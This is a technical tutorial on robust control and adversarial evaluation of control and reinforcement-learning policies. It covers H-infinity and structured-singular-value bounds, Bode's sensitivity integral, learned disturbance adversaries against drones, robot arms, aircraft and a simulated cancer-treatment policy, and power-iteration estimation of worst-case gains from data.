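A gain does not reflect how likely a disturbance is. Choosing a policy by its gain alone may therefore sacrifice everyday accuracy to guard against a pattern that never occurs. If reliable probabilities are available, measures such as CVaR (the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases) can incorporate them.

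Trustworthy probabilities for rare events are hard to get. In the opening example, an error of 50 had a chance of less than one in 30 billion per step, but only if successive pushes were independent. If the pushes persist, as wind does, the same error may be common. Treating model errors as random is even less accurate, because a drone that is heavier than its model is heavier on every step of every flight. A worst-case bound does not need these assumptions, but someone still has to decide which disturbances to include.

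### Units and frequency weights

The choice of error signal can also decide which policy ranks higher. Suppose the worst gust of unit strength moves a drone 1 m and tilts it 10 degrees under one policy, and moves it 2 m and tilts it 2 degrees under another. If the error signal combines metres and degrees, the errors are 10.0 and 2.8, and the second policy looks much better. If it combines metres and radians, the errors for the same flights are 1.02 and 2.00, and the first policy looks better.

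Engineers deal with this by choosing the units deliberately and by adding *frequency weights*, filters that make the disturbance or the error count more at some frequencies than at others. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, called weights on both signals essential in practice. For example, let the disturbance be the average of two successive values of an arbitrary signal v:

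w(t) = [v(t) + v(t−1)] / 2.

The filter leaves a steady push unchanged and removes a push that changes sign at every step, so fast disturbances count for less. The H-infinity norm from v to the error is 1.75 for the 1, 1, −1 loop and 2 for the other, so the worst-case ranking now agrees with the average.

*dkpy* (Adams, Dahdah and Forbes, 2025) applies weights to an aircraft that must follow roll commands with little sideslip and little control effort, despite wind and sensor noise. Each weight describes the frequencies at which a disturbance is likely or an error matters. Weights can also describe model errors. In an example from *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese), the model may be wrong by about 5% at low frequencies and by as much as 500% at very high ones, and tracking matters only for commands at frequencies up to 1 radian per second. The controller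 in that example keeps the tracking error below 7.6% of any such command for every machine that the model error allows.

A weight is an assumption about the disturbance. If the wind contains a full-strength wave that repeats every four steps, the errors will still be 2.24 times the size of the wave, so the figure of 1.75 does not bound them.

### Structured uncertainty and μ

Another objection is that worst-case bounds are too cautious, because the set often includes model errors that cannot happen. Suppose that a drone has one model error in a motor and another in a speed sensor. The motor error responds to the command and adds thrust, and the sensor error responds to the speed and distorts the reading. At some frequency, one unit of extra thrust changes the speed by 0.02 units, and one unit of reading error changes the command by 8 units. Ignoring all other effects, the matrix from the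 two errors' outputs back to their inputs is

M = [ 0  8 ; 0.02  0 ].

Its largest singular value is 8, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only if the combined model error has a gain below 1/8. But a signal that travels once around the drone's feedback loop must pass through both errors, and the rest of the loop multiplies it by 8 × 0.02 = 0.16. If the two errors have equal gains, an oscillation can sustain itself only when each gain reaches 2.5, because 0.16 × 2.5² = 1. The small-gain limit is therefore too strict by a factor of 20. It is this strict because it also covers errors that turn motor commands directly into false speed readings, which this drone does not have.

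Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced a measure that leaves out such impossible errors, the *structured singular value* μ. Let Δ be a matrix of model errors with the permitted structure, which in this case means that only its two diagonal entries may differ from zero. Then

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

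and μ is zero if no permitted Δ satisfies the equation. The size of Δ is its largest singular value. In the example μ is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The loop is stable for every permitted model error with a gain below 1 exactly when μ is at most 1 at every frequency. Doyle's 1985 paper points out that without μ, the caution can be unlimited. If the 0.02 in the example were zero, no motor or sensor error of any size could destabilise the loop, but the largest singular value would still be 8.

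Changing units gives a way to calculate μ. If the speed is measured in units one twentieth as large, the 0.02 and the 8 both become 0.4. The largest singular value falls to 0.4, which equals μ, while the gains of the two model errors stay the same. In general, a computer searches for the scaling that makes the largest singular value as small as possible, and the result is always an upper bound on μ. Dahleh and colleagues note that the bound is exact for up to three separate errors. For larger numbers, Doyle reported in 1985 that extensive numerical experiments had found no gap larger than about 15%. Calculating μ exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Structured Input-Output Modeling and Robust Stability Analysis of Compressible Flows* (2024) notes, so no fast method for all cases is known.

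The same calculation can test an error bound and stability together. The engineer adds a fictitious model error that feeds the error signal back in as a disturbance. If the loop is stable for every fictitious error of permitted size, the error bound holds for every permitted model error. This test is stronger than checking the nominal machine's gain and the loop's stability separately, because a loop can remain stable under a model error and still perform badly.

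Adams and colleagues check the condition only at a finite list of frequencies, so they could miss a narrow peak between two of them. Their design method alternates between improving the controller and improving the scaling, and may miss the best combination. The theory also assumes a linear loop, but a neural network policy makes the loop nonlinear. Some recent work, such as *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025), estimates μ from measurements.

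### Duration and reward

An energy gain is the same for an error of 10 m lasting one step as for an error of 1 m lasting 100 steps, though the 10 m error may cause a collision with a wall when the 1 m error would not. A peak-to-peak gain limits the size of the error but not how long it lasts.

Even so, an energy bound limits how often large errors occur. If the disturbance has a total energy of 20, the error energy of the 1, 1, −1 loop is at most 5 × 20 = 100. The error can reach 2 m on at most 25 steps, since each of those steps accounts for at least 4 units of energy. The H2 norm also limits the size of any single error to √3 × √20, or about 7.7 m.

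A small gain also doesn't show that a policy does its job. If the error is the movement that the wind causes, a drone parked on the ground with its motors off has a gain close to zero, but it delivers nothing. The connection to reward is direct only when the reward itself penalises the error signal. If the reward at each step is −|e(t)|², the energy bound from the previous section gives

return ≥ −γ² Σ |w(t)|² − V(x₀),

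where V(x₀) is the allowance for the starting state. This holds with or without discounting, since a discount factor only reduces the later penalties. Other rewards do not fit so neatly. The 100-point penalty for a crash in Al Tasim and Sun's simulation is a sudden jump, and a bound on path error translates into a bound on return only if it also rules out crashes.

### When the global gain is infinite

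A useful policy can have an infinite gain. Take a machine whose next state is

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u(t)| ≤ 1,

where the error is x itself. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. At x = 5 this growth is exactly 1, which is the most that the actuator can cancel. Once |x| exceeds 5, no policy can bring the machine back unless a disturbance happens to help. A single push of 5.1 from rest therefore leads to an error that grows forever, although the disturbance has a finite energy of about 26. Every policy for this machine has an infinite gain, so the global gain cannot tell a good policy from a useless one.

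The policy that cancels 1.2x as far as the limit allows keeps the state within the range where the cancellation is complete, as long as no push exceeds 5/6. The next state is then just the latest push, so the gain for these disturbances is 1. A steady push even slightly stronger than 5/6 eventually makes the state grow without bound, but the state can recover from a single push that is much stronger. After a push of 4.9 from rest, it returns to zero, though this takes 22 steps.

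The useful figure here is a *local gain*, like the one Junnarkar and colleagues use, which holds only within stated limits. The underlying problem is that closed loops with unstable components are only locally stable. Stein lists this among the basic facts of control in *Respect the Unstable* (2003).

### Bode's integral

Even with unlimited force, feedback cannot reduce the error at every frequency. The *sensitivity* S(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω, compared with the effect without feedback. Values below 1 are improvements. For a linear loop with one command and one measurement, whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, Hendrik Bode's integral states that

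∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = π Σ Re(p).

The sum runs over the unstable modes of the machine and the controller, and Re(p) is the growth rate of each mode. If there are no unstable modes, the right-hand side is zero, and every improvement at one frequency requires an equal deterioration elsewhere on this logarithmic scale. With an unstable mode, the deterioration must exceed the improvement. Engineers call this tradeoff the *waterbed effect*.

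On real hardware, the designer cannot spread the deterioration thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies, because above some frequency, the *available bandwidth*, nobody can predict the machine's response well enough to shape it. Stein illustrated the consequence with a stick balanced on a hand. Its unstable mode grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length, and a person's available bandwidth is about 2 Hz. The lowest peak sensitivity achievable over that range is about 1.7 for a 2 m stick and 12 for a 10 cm stick. At 12, even a tiny imperfection in the person's response can make the stick fall.

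The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. Stein's estimate of its peak sensitivity is

exp[(πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ],

where Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the controller should perform well and Ωₐ is the available bandwidth. With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, all in radians per second, the peak is 1.73. A peak of at most 1.31 would have guaranteed the phase margin in the military specification, which is a measure of how much extra delay a loop can tolerate. Stein recalled that design teams argued for years over who was doing something wrong, when this short calculation would have shown that the aircraft could barely meet the specification at all.

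In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) confirmed the general argument with detailed models of the X-29 but disagreed with Stein about the source of the bandwidth limit. Stein had put the first structural vibrations at about 40 radians per second, but they began near 70. In the models, the peak sensitivity was 1.3 in the least unstable flight condition and either 2.0 or 2.7 in the most unstable one, depending on the control mode.

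Bode's integral applies to every linear controller, including those found by training. A neural network policy is not linear, but for small disturbances around steady flight it usually behaves much like a linear controller, which is subject to the integral's limits. A policy that has learned to reject slow gusts very well may therefore be worse at rejecting faster ones. A lower error in the tested frequency band is weak evidence of robustness unless someone has also measured the error outside it.

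*Feedback control of vortex shedding using data-driven modelling* (2026) describes controllers designed to suppress the swirls that break away behind an obstacle in a fluid flow. Controllers based on more detailed models also acted to suppress faster motions, which raised the sensitivity at other frequencies. In the full nonlinear simulation, disturbances amplified at those frequencies interacted with the motions being suppressed until the feedback loop became unstable.

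## Searching for the worst disturbance against a fixed policy

A designer who has a trained policy and a simulator can search for bad disturbances directly, by holding the policy fixed and optimising the disturbance to do as much damage as possible. The fixed policy and the machine it controls form an environment in which the disturbance is the action and the damage is the reward. Any algorithm that can train a policy can therefore train an adversary to choose the disturbance. The method works for neural networks and needs no formula for the machine, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage.

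### The cost curve

Ogunmolu, Gans and Summers (2017), in *Robust Zero-Sum Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on neural network policies for simulated robot arms. They used the game form of the gain, in which the adversary pays for the disturbance energy it uses. At each step the adversary scores

c(x, u) − γ|w|²,

where the task cost c grows as the arm gets further from its target. Here γ itself is the price of disturbance energy, whereas the game in the earlier section had a price of γ².

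For a chosen γ, the search maximises the total score over the disturbance. The optimiser is iterative LQG, which handles a nonlinear loop by solving a series of simpler problems:

1. Run the closed loop with a first guess at the disturbance and record the trajectory.
2. Near this trajectory, replace the dynamics with a linear model and the score with a quadratic one. Ogunmolu and colleagues fitted the linear model to sample runs, so they did not need the robot's equations.
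3. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, find the change in the disturbance that most increases the score from there to the end.
4. Run the loop with the new disturbance and return to step 2.

The change in step 3 has the form

δw = −Q_ww⁻¹ (Q_w + Q_wx δx),

where Q is the approximate score from that step onwards, the subscripts denote derivatives, and δx is the distance of the state from the recorded trajectory. The result is a planned push plus a reaction to what the robot does. Ogunmolu and colleagues ran ten iterations for each γ, repeated the search for other values, and plotted the cost against γ.

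A small example shows what such a curve looks like. Suppose a robot's hand stops 1 cm from its target when undisturbed, and a single push w moves it another 2w cm, so the gain is 2. The adversary chooses w to maximise (1 + 2w)² − γw². For γ above 4, the best push is 2/(γ − 4), and the error is γ/(γ − 4).

| Price γ | Worst push | Error | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
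| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 4.4 | 5 | 11 | 121 |

When γ is large, the adversary does almost nothing and the curve is flat. As γ falls towards 4 (the square of the gain), the cost grows without limit. When γ is 4 or less, the quadratic score no longer has a maximum, and the formula in step 3 no longer works. Ogunmolu and colleagues suggest either adding a large constant to the matrix or replacing it with the identity matrix, which turns the update into a plain gradient step.

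The *critical γ* is the penalty at which performance first becomes unacceptable as γ is lowered from a high value. A fragile policy has a high critical γ, because even an adversary that is heavily penalized for each push can ruin its performance. In the example, the critical γ is 4 if "unacceptable" means an unlimited cost, and 8 if it means an error above 2 cm. The critical γ therefore equals the squared gain only under the first definition.

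The paper measures robustness by the inverse of the "lowest value of γ for which the adversary's policy causes unacceptable performance". Taken literally, that value is zero for any policy that can fail, because a disturbance whose damage outweighs its penalty at one γ also does so at every lower γ. The useful number is the highest such value, which a downward sweep reaches first. The paper's general description also penalises the length of the disturbance vector, although its formula for the robot arm uses the squared length. In a linear loop with a squared error, penalising the length would give no threshold, because doubling the disturbance quadruples the damage but only doubles the penalty.

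Ogunmolu and colleagues note that fixing γ amounts to an assumption about how strong the adversary is. The reason is simple. Let w* be the disturbance with the best score at some price, and let C(w) be the total task cost under w. For any w with no more energy than w*,

C(w) ≤ C(w*) − γ(‖w*‖² − ‖w‖²) ≤ C(w*).

So no disturbance with the same energy or less does more damage than w*. A tester who records the energy of w* along with the cost can therefore convert the penalty on disturbance energy into a limit on it, which is easier to compare with real wind or sensor errors. This holds only if the search has found the true maximum.

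### Two robot arms

In the main test, a simulated arm had to push a peg into a hole. The team trained the neural network with guided policy search, which first finds simple controllers for several starting positions and then trains one network to imitate them. With the network frozen, the adversary caused a sharp drop in performance when the disturbance penalty γ was below 1.5, and the arm struggled to reach the hole. The drop shrank steadily as γ increased beyond that.

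A critical γ is useful for little beyond comparing policies that do the same task with the same cost. If the cost were just half the squared distance from the target, a threshold of 1.5 would mean a squared gain of 3. The value can't be read that way here because the cost also contains a term proportional to the distance, each run has a limited length, and the threshold marks where the arm visibly failed. In another test, a policy that had to balance a two-link arm upright became unstable for γ below 10¹². Read as a squared gain, that would mean an amplification of about a million. The value more probably reflects the scaling of the cost or trouble in the search, and it does not mean that the balancing policy is a trillion times as fragile as the peg policy.

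A 2018 version of the work adds runs on the KUKA youBot, a wheeled robot. In these runs the team optimised the controller and the adversary together, so the results show how the game between them behaves but do not test a fixed policy.

### A search gives only a lower bound

Any disturbance that a search finds is one that could happen, if the set of allowed disturbances is right. The ratio of error to disturbance that it produces is therefore a lower bound on the gain:

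‖e‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ gain, for every w the search has tried.

A disturbance that causes a large error proves that the policy's worst-case error is at least that large, and anyone can replay the disturbance to confirm it. A search that finds no such disturbance proves very little, because the policy may be robust or the search may have been too weak. Suppose that searches find peak errors of 5 m for one drone policy and 3 m for another. The second policy could still have the larger worst-case error, because its search may have missed a disturbance that causes an error of 30 m.

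A gradient search for the worst disturbance can fail if it starts from zero disturbance. In a linear loop at rest with a squared error, the gradient of the score is zero at that point, so the search never moves. For example, the loop with impulse response 1, 1, −1 has a squared gain of 5. With a penalty of 4 per unit of squared disturbance, the adversary's score has no upper limit, yet the search finds no damage. Starting from one or more small random disturbances fixes this.

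*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports much the same fault in published code. A common training method for robust policies searches for the small sensor error that most changes the policy's output. The gradient is zero when there is no sensor error, so the search needs random noise to move away from that point. A bug in the original code made the noise tiny early in training, and most later codebases copied the bug.

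Even a search that works properly may stop at a local maximum. Iterative LQG improves a disturbance by small changes, so it may never find the worst gust pattern if that pattern is very different from the first guess. The critical γ it finds is then too low, which makes the policy look more robust than it is.

### A new adversary for each policy

In *best-response evaluation*, the tester guards against a weak search by training a new adversary from scratch against each frozen policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test policies that schedule a prostate cancer drug for simulated patients.

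In their model, drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cancer cells compete. Each month the policy decides whether to give the drug, based on the history of a blood marker. Pausing the drug lets the sensitive cells recover and hold back the resistant ones. The adversary also acts each month, proposing one of 32 settings of the parameters that control how the patient's cancer cells grow and compete. The proposal takes effect with probability ρ, and otherwise the simulator picks a setting at random. Xie and colleagues trained a separate adversary for every policy and every positive ρ, using 2,000 updates of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

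They compared a policy trained on the unaltered model against continuous treatment and against a rule from a small clinical trial. The rule pauses the drug when the marker has halved and resumes it when the marker returns to its old level. The table gives the average number of months before the cancer progressed, out of a possible 65.

| Policy | Unaltered model | Random changes (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 1 |
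|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 50.35 | 45.74 | 39.12 | 17.46 |
| Clinical rule | 29.58 | 19.04 | 17.92 | 11.65 |
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 16.11 | 15.68 | 12.72 |

The learned policy lost less than five months under random changes and almost 33 under an adversary with full control. At ρ = 1, the clinical rule did worse than continuous treatment. That is plausible in this model, because pausing the drug helps only if the sensitive cells hold back the resistant ones, and the adversary can keep choosing the version of the model in which they barely do. These figures are averages over 1,000 simulated patients. The adversary minimises the average, so individual patients may do much worse.

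Xie and colleagues point out that each performance figure is an "upper estimate of the exact robust value", because a better adversary might lower it further. The true worst case cannot improve as ρ rises, since an adversary can always choose at random. In their tables, however, the measured average for the clinical rule rose from 19.04 months at ρ = 0 to 19.13 at ρ = 0.1. The difference may be chance, but this adversary did no measurable harm beyond what random changes did.

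Xie and colleagues trained the learned policy three times, and the three versions performed almost identically in the unaltered model, at 50.3 to 50.4 months. At ρ = 1 they averaged 14.9, 16.0 and 21.5 months. The version that averaged 21.5 months may be more robust, or its adversary may have trained badly. Training several adversaries against each version would help distinguish these explanations.

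### How many attackers are enough?

Andam and colleagues studied this problem on a much larger scale. They tested policies for three simulated robots that run or hop: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. At each step, the adversary could shift every sensor reading by up to ε, set to 0.15, 0.075 and 0.05 for the three robots respectively. The result is a return under this limit on the disturbance, rather than a gain.

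They used three kinds of learned attacker:

- **Robust SARSA (RS)** trains a network to predict the return that follows each action, then looks for sensor errors that lead the policy to actions with a poor prediction.
- **SA-RL** trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to output the false sensor readings directly.
- **PA-AD** also trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, but the adversary outputs the action that it wants the robot to take. A gradient step then finds sensor errors that push the policy towards that action. This can be an easier problem, because a robot usually has fewer motors than sensor readings.

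Each attacker has its own settings, such as its learning rate, and a poor choice makes it weak. Andam and colleagues therefore searched a grid of settings. For each policy, they used 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 RS attackers, a total of 2,328. They estimate that earlier work usually used 30 to 200. The PA-AD attackers covered 432 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. The listed options give 200 combinations for SA-RL and 144 for RS, so the total corresponds to 776 combinations with three seeds each.

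To find out whether the attacker had to be tuned separately for each policy, they ran the 432 PA-AD settings against policies from six training methods and picked out the strongest 5% of settings for each, about 22. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of settings in both divided by the number in either, and found that it was low. A tester who tunes an attacker on one policy and reuses it on the next may therefore have a strong attack on one and a weak attack on the other, even though the comparison looks fair.

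A search that tries only a few settings may miss a policy's real weakness. Suppose that only the strongest 5% of settings reveal it and that the tester picks settings at random. The chance of missing all of the strong ones is 77% with 5 settings, 21% with 30 and 6% with 56. Andam and colleagues compared random and grid searches for RS attackers against one training method. Random searches with 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings never found a stronger attack than the full grid did, but they came closer as the number of settings grew.

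The next table shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any attack. SA-Reg and Radial are training methods that limit how much sensor errors can change the policy's behaviour or its training loss. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA train the policy alongside an adversary, and WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return. Andam and colleagues propose the Advis method.

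| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

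WocaR-RL had the lowest return under attack on all three robots, but the highest return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d when there was no attack. Someone choosing a method by ordinary test scores would therefore have picked WocaR-RL for those two robots.

The choice of attackers can also reverse a ranking. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA had a return of 4,701 under the strongest SA-RL attack and 3,737 under the strongest PA-AD attack, while Advis had returns of 2,155 and 3,620. A tester using only these two kinds of attacker would have judged PA-ATLA far more robust. RS attacks then reduced the return to 1,624 for PA-ATLA but only to 3,190 for Advis, so PA-ATLA's lowest return fell below Advis's, which was still 2,155. The gap of about 530 is not decisive, because both figures have standard deviations above 1,200, but PA-ATLA no longer appeared more robust.

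Averaging over attackers can hide the failures the search was meant to find. When Andam and colleagues ranked five policies by mean or median return over 432 PA-AD attackers, the top policy had some catastrophic results, while the one they judged most robust had none. They recommend reporting the minimum return or CVaR, the average return over the most damaging attackers.

Their minimum is still taken over averages, though. They ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the episodes before averaging. A return of 4,111 is therefore typical under the strongest attacker, and single episodes may have gone much worse. They also used the full set of attackers both to choose each training method's final settings and to score it, which probably inflates the scores a little.

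Advis itself uses no learned attacker during training. For each recorded state, it calculates how far a permitted sensor error could move the policy's output. From this it estimates a worst-case probability for each action that the policy took, lower than the real one if the action turned out well and higher if it turned out badly. It then reweights the recorded episodes:

estimated return under attack = (1/N) Σᵢ ρᵢRᵢ,

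where Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and ρᵢ is the product, over all its steps, of the worst-case probability divided by the real one. (This ρ has nothing to do with the ρ in the cancer model.) Training then improves this estimate along with the ordinary return, without any extra episodes or networks. Products of many ratios can explode or shrink to nothing, so the method works with short stretches of each episode and raises ε gradually.

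A large evaluation takes a lot of computing time. The six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours for each robot, or roughly 36 minutes for each attacker. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same 2,328 attackers on eight methods, which takes about 11,056 CPU-hours for each robot. To save time, its procedure first tests each candidate policy against 40 RS attackers and discards the policies that do badly. Discarding them is safe because a policy that fails against 40 attackers will also fail against the full set, but passing this first round is much weaker evidence that a policy is robust.

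### Path errors of a small aircraft

These robot results are all returns. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) reports path errors in metres, which are closer to the worst-case error of robust control. The researchers simulated a 4.9 kg aircraft with a 2.1 m wingspan, flying figure-of-eight paths in random gusts and steady winds of 3 to 7 m/s. The adversary added errors to the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments, but it did not control the wind. The limits on the errors' size and rate of change came from flight data.

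One study compared a learned policy with a conventional controller in 1,000 simulated flights per condition. The coefficient errors were random in one condition and chosen by an adversary in the other.

| Average peak path error | Random errors | Adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 6.50 m | 8.02 m |
| Conventional controller | 9.90 m | 12.12 m |

The paper calls this quantity the maximum path error. It is the largest error at any time during one flight, and each figure in the table is the average of that maximum over the 1,000 flights. Some flights must therefore have exceeded 8.02 m, but the table does not show by how much.

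An earlier comparison in the same paper covered policies trained for 100 or 500 rounds, either with random errors or against an adversary. The policies trained against an adversary for 500 rounds did best. Their peak error averaged 6.46 m and rarely exceeded 15 m. The other groups averaged between 8.5 and 10.9 m, but single flights reached about 25 m.

Marquis and colleagues trained the adversary in that comparison against a separate conventional controller, so that no learned policy would face an adversary made specifically for it. This treats the policies equally, but the adversary is then not a best response, and the errors that hurt the conventional controller most may be fairly harmless to a learned one. They do not say which controller they trained the adversary against for the comparison in the table.

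The adversary raised the average peak by 23% for the learned policy and by 22% for the conventional controller. These increases are modest for an adversary that can choose its errors at every step, and its reward may be part of the reason. That reward is the negative of the policy's, and the policy earns up to 0.5 points per step for its position along each axis, in proportion to e^(−0.37d) for an error of d metres. At 10 m, the policy has already lost 97.5% of those points, so pushing the aircraft from 10 m to 25 m off its path gains the adversary only about 0.01 points per step, while driving a single control to its limit gains it about 0.7. An adversary trained to maximise the peak distance might well have found larger errors for both controllers.

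## Estimating the worst-case gain from data

A tester can find the worst disturbance for a stable linear loop by applying chosen disturbances and recording the errors, without a learned adversary or a model of the machine. The usual method is *power iteration*, which uses each recorded error to construct a more harmful disturbance for the next experiment. The ratio of error to disturbance then rises towards the H-infinity norm, which is the loop's energy gain.

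### Power iteration with time reversal

Suppose that every experiment starts with the loop at rest and lasts n steps. One round goes as follows:

1. Apply a disturbance w and record the error e. The ratio ‖e‖₂/‖w‖₂ is the current estimate of the gain.
2. Reverse e in time, so that its last value comes first, and apply the result as a new disturbance.
3. Reverse the error from this second experiment, scale it to unit energy, and use it as w in the next round.

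The table shows the method applied to the loop with impulse response 1, 1, −1 in four-step experiments. It omits the scaling to keep the numbers whole, since scaling doesn't change the ratios in a linear loop.

| Round | Disturbance | Error | Gain | Reversed error | Response to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, 0 | 1.73 | 0, −1, 1, 1 | 0, −1, 0, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 0, −1, 0 | 3, 3, −4, −1 | 1.87 | −1, −4, 3, 3 | −1, −5, 0, 10 |
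| 3 | 10, 0, −5, −1 | 10, 10, −15, −6 | 1.91 | | |

The first disturbance is a single push. After one round, its signs match those of the worst pattern for this loop (1, 0, −1, 0). Further rounds raise the gain to 1.96, the maximum for any disturbance over four steps.

In matrix form, the experiment is e = Tw, where the entry of T in row t and column s is h(t−s), the effect at time t of a unit push at time s. The error energy is wᵀTᵀTw, and its gradient, which shows how to change each push, is 2TᵀTw. Computing the gradient therefore requires the transpose Tᵀ, also called the *adjoint*. Its entries are h(s−t), so it describes a machine that responds to future inputs, which nobody can build. The reversal works because h depends only on the time difference, so reversing the real machine's input and output in time replaces t−s with s−t. The second experiment therefore gives the whole gradient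 at once, up to a factor of two.

Each round multiplies the disturbance by TᵀT. The part that the loop amplifies most grows fastest and eventually dominates, unless the starting disturbance contained none of it, which is very unlikely if the start is random. *On the Approximation of Toeplitz Operators for Nonparametric H∞-norm Estimation* (Tu, Boczar and Recht, 2017) credits the time-reversal trick to Bo Wahlberg and colleagues.

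### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Like any search, power iteration gives a lower bound on the gain if the measurements are exact. The bound still holds if the recording stops early, because any later error would only raise the ratio.

How close the bound gets to the true norm depends on how long a disturbance keeps affecting the loop. For the 1, 1, −1 loop, 100 steps are enough to reach 2.235, compared with a true norm of 2.236. The loop e(t) = 0.99e(t−1) + w(t) has a norm of 100, but the largest gain any disturbance can produce over 100 steps is only about 45, so a test of that length makes the loop look much safer than it is. Over 1,000 steps, the largest gain is about 96.

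Sensor noise can push the estimate above the true gain. Suppose the disturbance has an energy of 1, the test lasts 100 steps, and the noise in each reading has a variance of 0.01. The noise adds 1 to the error energy on average, which raises the measured energy ratio from 5 to 6 and the gain, its square root, from 2.24 to 2.45. A disturbance with an energy of 100 would reduce the measured ratio to 5.01, but a real machine may not tolerate a disturbance that strong or may stop behaving linearly.

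With several disturbances and error signals, reversing time is not enough, because the transpose also swaps inputs and outputs. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* handles this by applying one reversed signal to one input at a time, reading one output, and adding up the results. For three disturbances and three errors, the second step of each round takes nine experiments instead of one. The paper also adapts power iteration to estimate a lower bound on μ, the measure that leaves out impossible model errors. In simulations, the results were comparable to those from MATLAB's Robust Control Toolbox, which needs a model.

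Engineers have used power iteration on physical equipment too. In *Iterative data-driven H-infinity norm estimation of multivariable systems*, Oomen, van der Maas and colleagues applied a version for several inputs and outputs to active vibration isolation. They estimated the size of a model's error, which a robust controller then had to tolerate. *Reset-free data-driven gain estimation* describes a variant that works during continuous operation, so the machine doesn't have to return to rest before every experiment, which can be inconvenient.

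A loop with a neural network policy is generally not linear, so reversing time no longer gives the exact gradient. Power iteration can still produce disturbances to try, and each ratio measured from rest is still a lower bound on the worst-case gain. Barenthin, Mosskull and colleagues used power iteration this way in *Validation of Stability for an Induction Machine Drive Using Power Iterations* to refine the estimated gain of a nonlinear electric drive. For a learned policy, the method should work best with small disturbances around steady operation, where the loop is close to linear.

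Recorded data can also give an upper bound, but only with further assumptions. *Data-driven Estimator Synthesis with Instantaneous Noise* (2025) assumes a linear system and a known limit on the noise. It designs an estimator of the system's unmeasured signals whose worst-case error gain stays below a stated value for every system that could have produced the recordings. The true system is one of these, so the bound holds for it. If the noise exceeds the assumed limit, the true system may not be in this set, and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

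### Is one number cheaper than a whole model?

Tu, Boczar and Recht tested in two papers whether estimating the norm takes much less data than estimating a model of the loop. They found that it mostly does not, even though the norm is a single number and a model may have hundreds of parameters.

The 2017 paper concerns the length of the experiment. Let ρ be the loop's *stability radius*, a number below 1 that is close to 1 if the effect of a push fades slowly. Roughly speaking, the best n-step disturbance comes within ε of the norm if n is at least a constant times

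(1/(1−ρ)²) × √(‖H‖∞/ε).

Doubling the length of the experiment cuts the error by about a factor of four. The formula does not give the number of rounds power iteration needs to find the best disturbance, and Tu and colleagues left this question open.

They then compared power iteration with fitting a model, using a loop whose impulse response is a, a, 0, 0, …. Its norm is 2a. The largest gain an n-step experiment can show is 2a·cos(π/(2n+1)), so coming within 0.01 of the norm takes 16 steps if a = 1 and 1,571 steps if a = 10,000. Fitting a model requires applying a single push, reading off the two numbers and repeating the test to average out the noise. The number of repetitions does not depend on a, so power iteration can need arbitrarily more data than identifying the entire loop. The comparison is somewhat unfair to power iteration, though, because it uses absolute error. Coming within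 0.5% of the norm takes 16 steps for every value of a.

That result left open whether a better algorithm could do the job with less data. Tu, Boczar and Recht (2018), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for H∞-Norm Estimation*, answered most of this question with limits that apply to every algorithm. They considered loops whose response to a push ends after r steps. The tester runs N experiments, each with a disturbance energy of at most M², and every reading contains random noise with standard deviation σ. For a *passive* tester, who chooses disturbances without looking at earlier results, the average error for some such loop is at least a constant times

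(σ/M) √(r log r / N).

The limit holds when N is large enough and the disturbances are varied enough to determine all r coefficients of the impulse response. Fitting those coefficients gives an estimate of the whole frequency response with an error of the same order as the limit. In the worst case, a passive tester therefore needs as much data to estimate the norm as to estimate the full model, up to a constant factor.

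An *active* tester, who can adapt each disturbance to earlier results as power iteration does, faces the slightly weaker limit

(σ/M) √(r / N),

again times a constant. Adapting can therefore reduce the number of experiments by at most a factor of about log r, which is 4.6 for a response of 100 steps. Tu and colleagues knew of no algorithm that achieves this saving in general. One does exist if the worst frequency is known to lie on a fixed grid of about r points. It treats each frequency like a slot machine with an unknown payout and concentrates on the ones that pay best.

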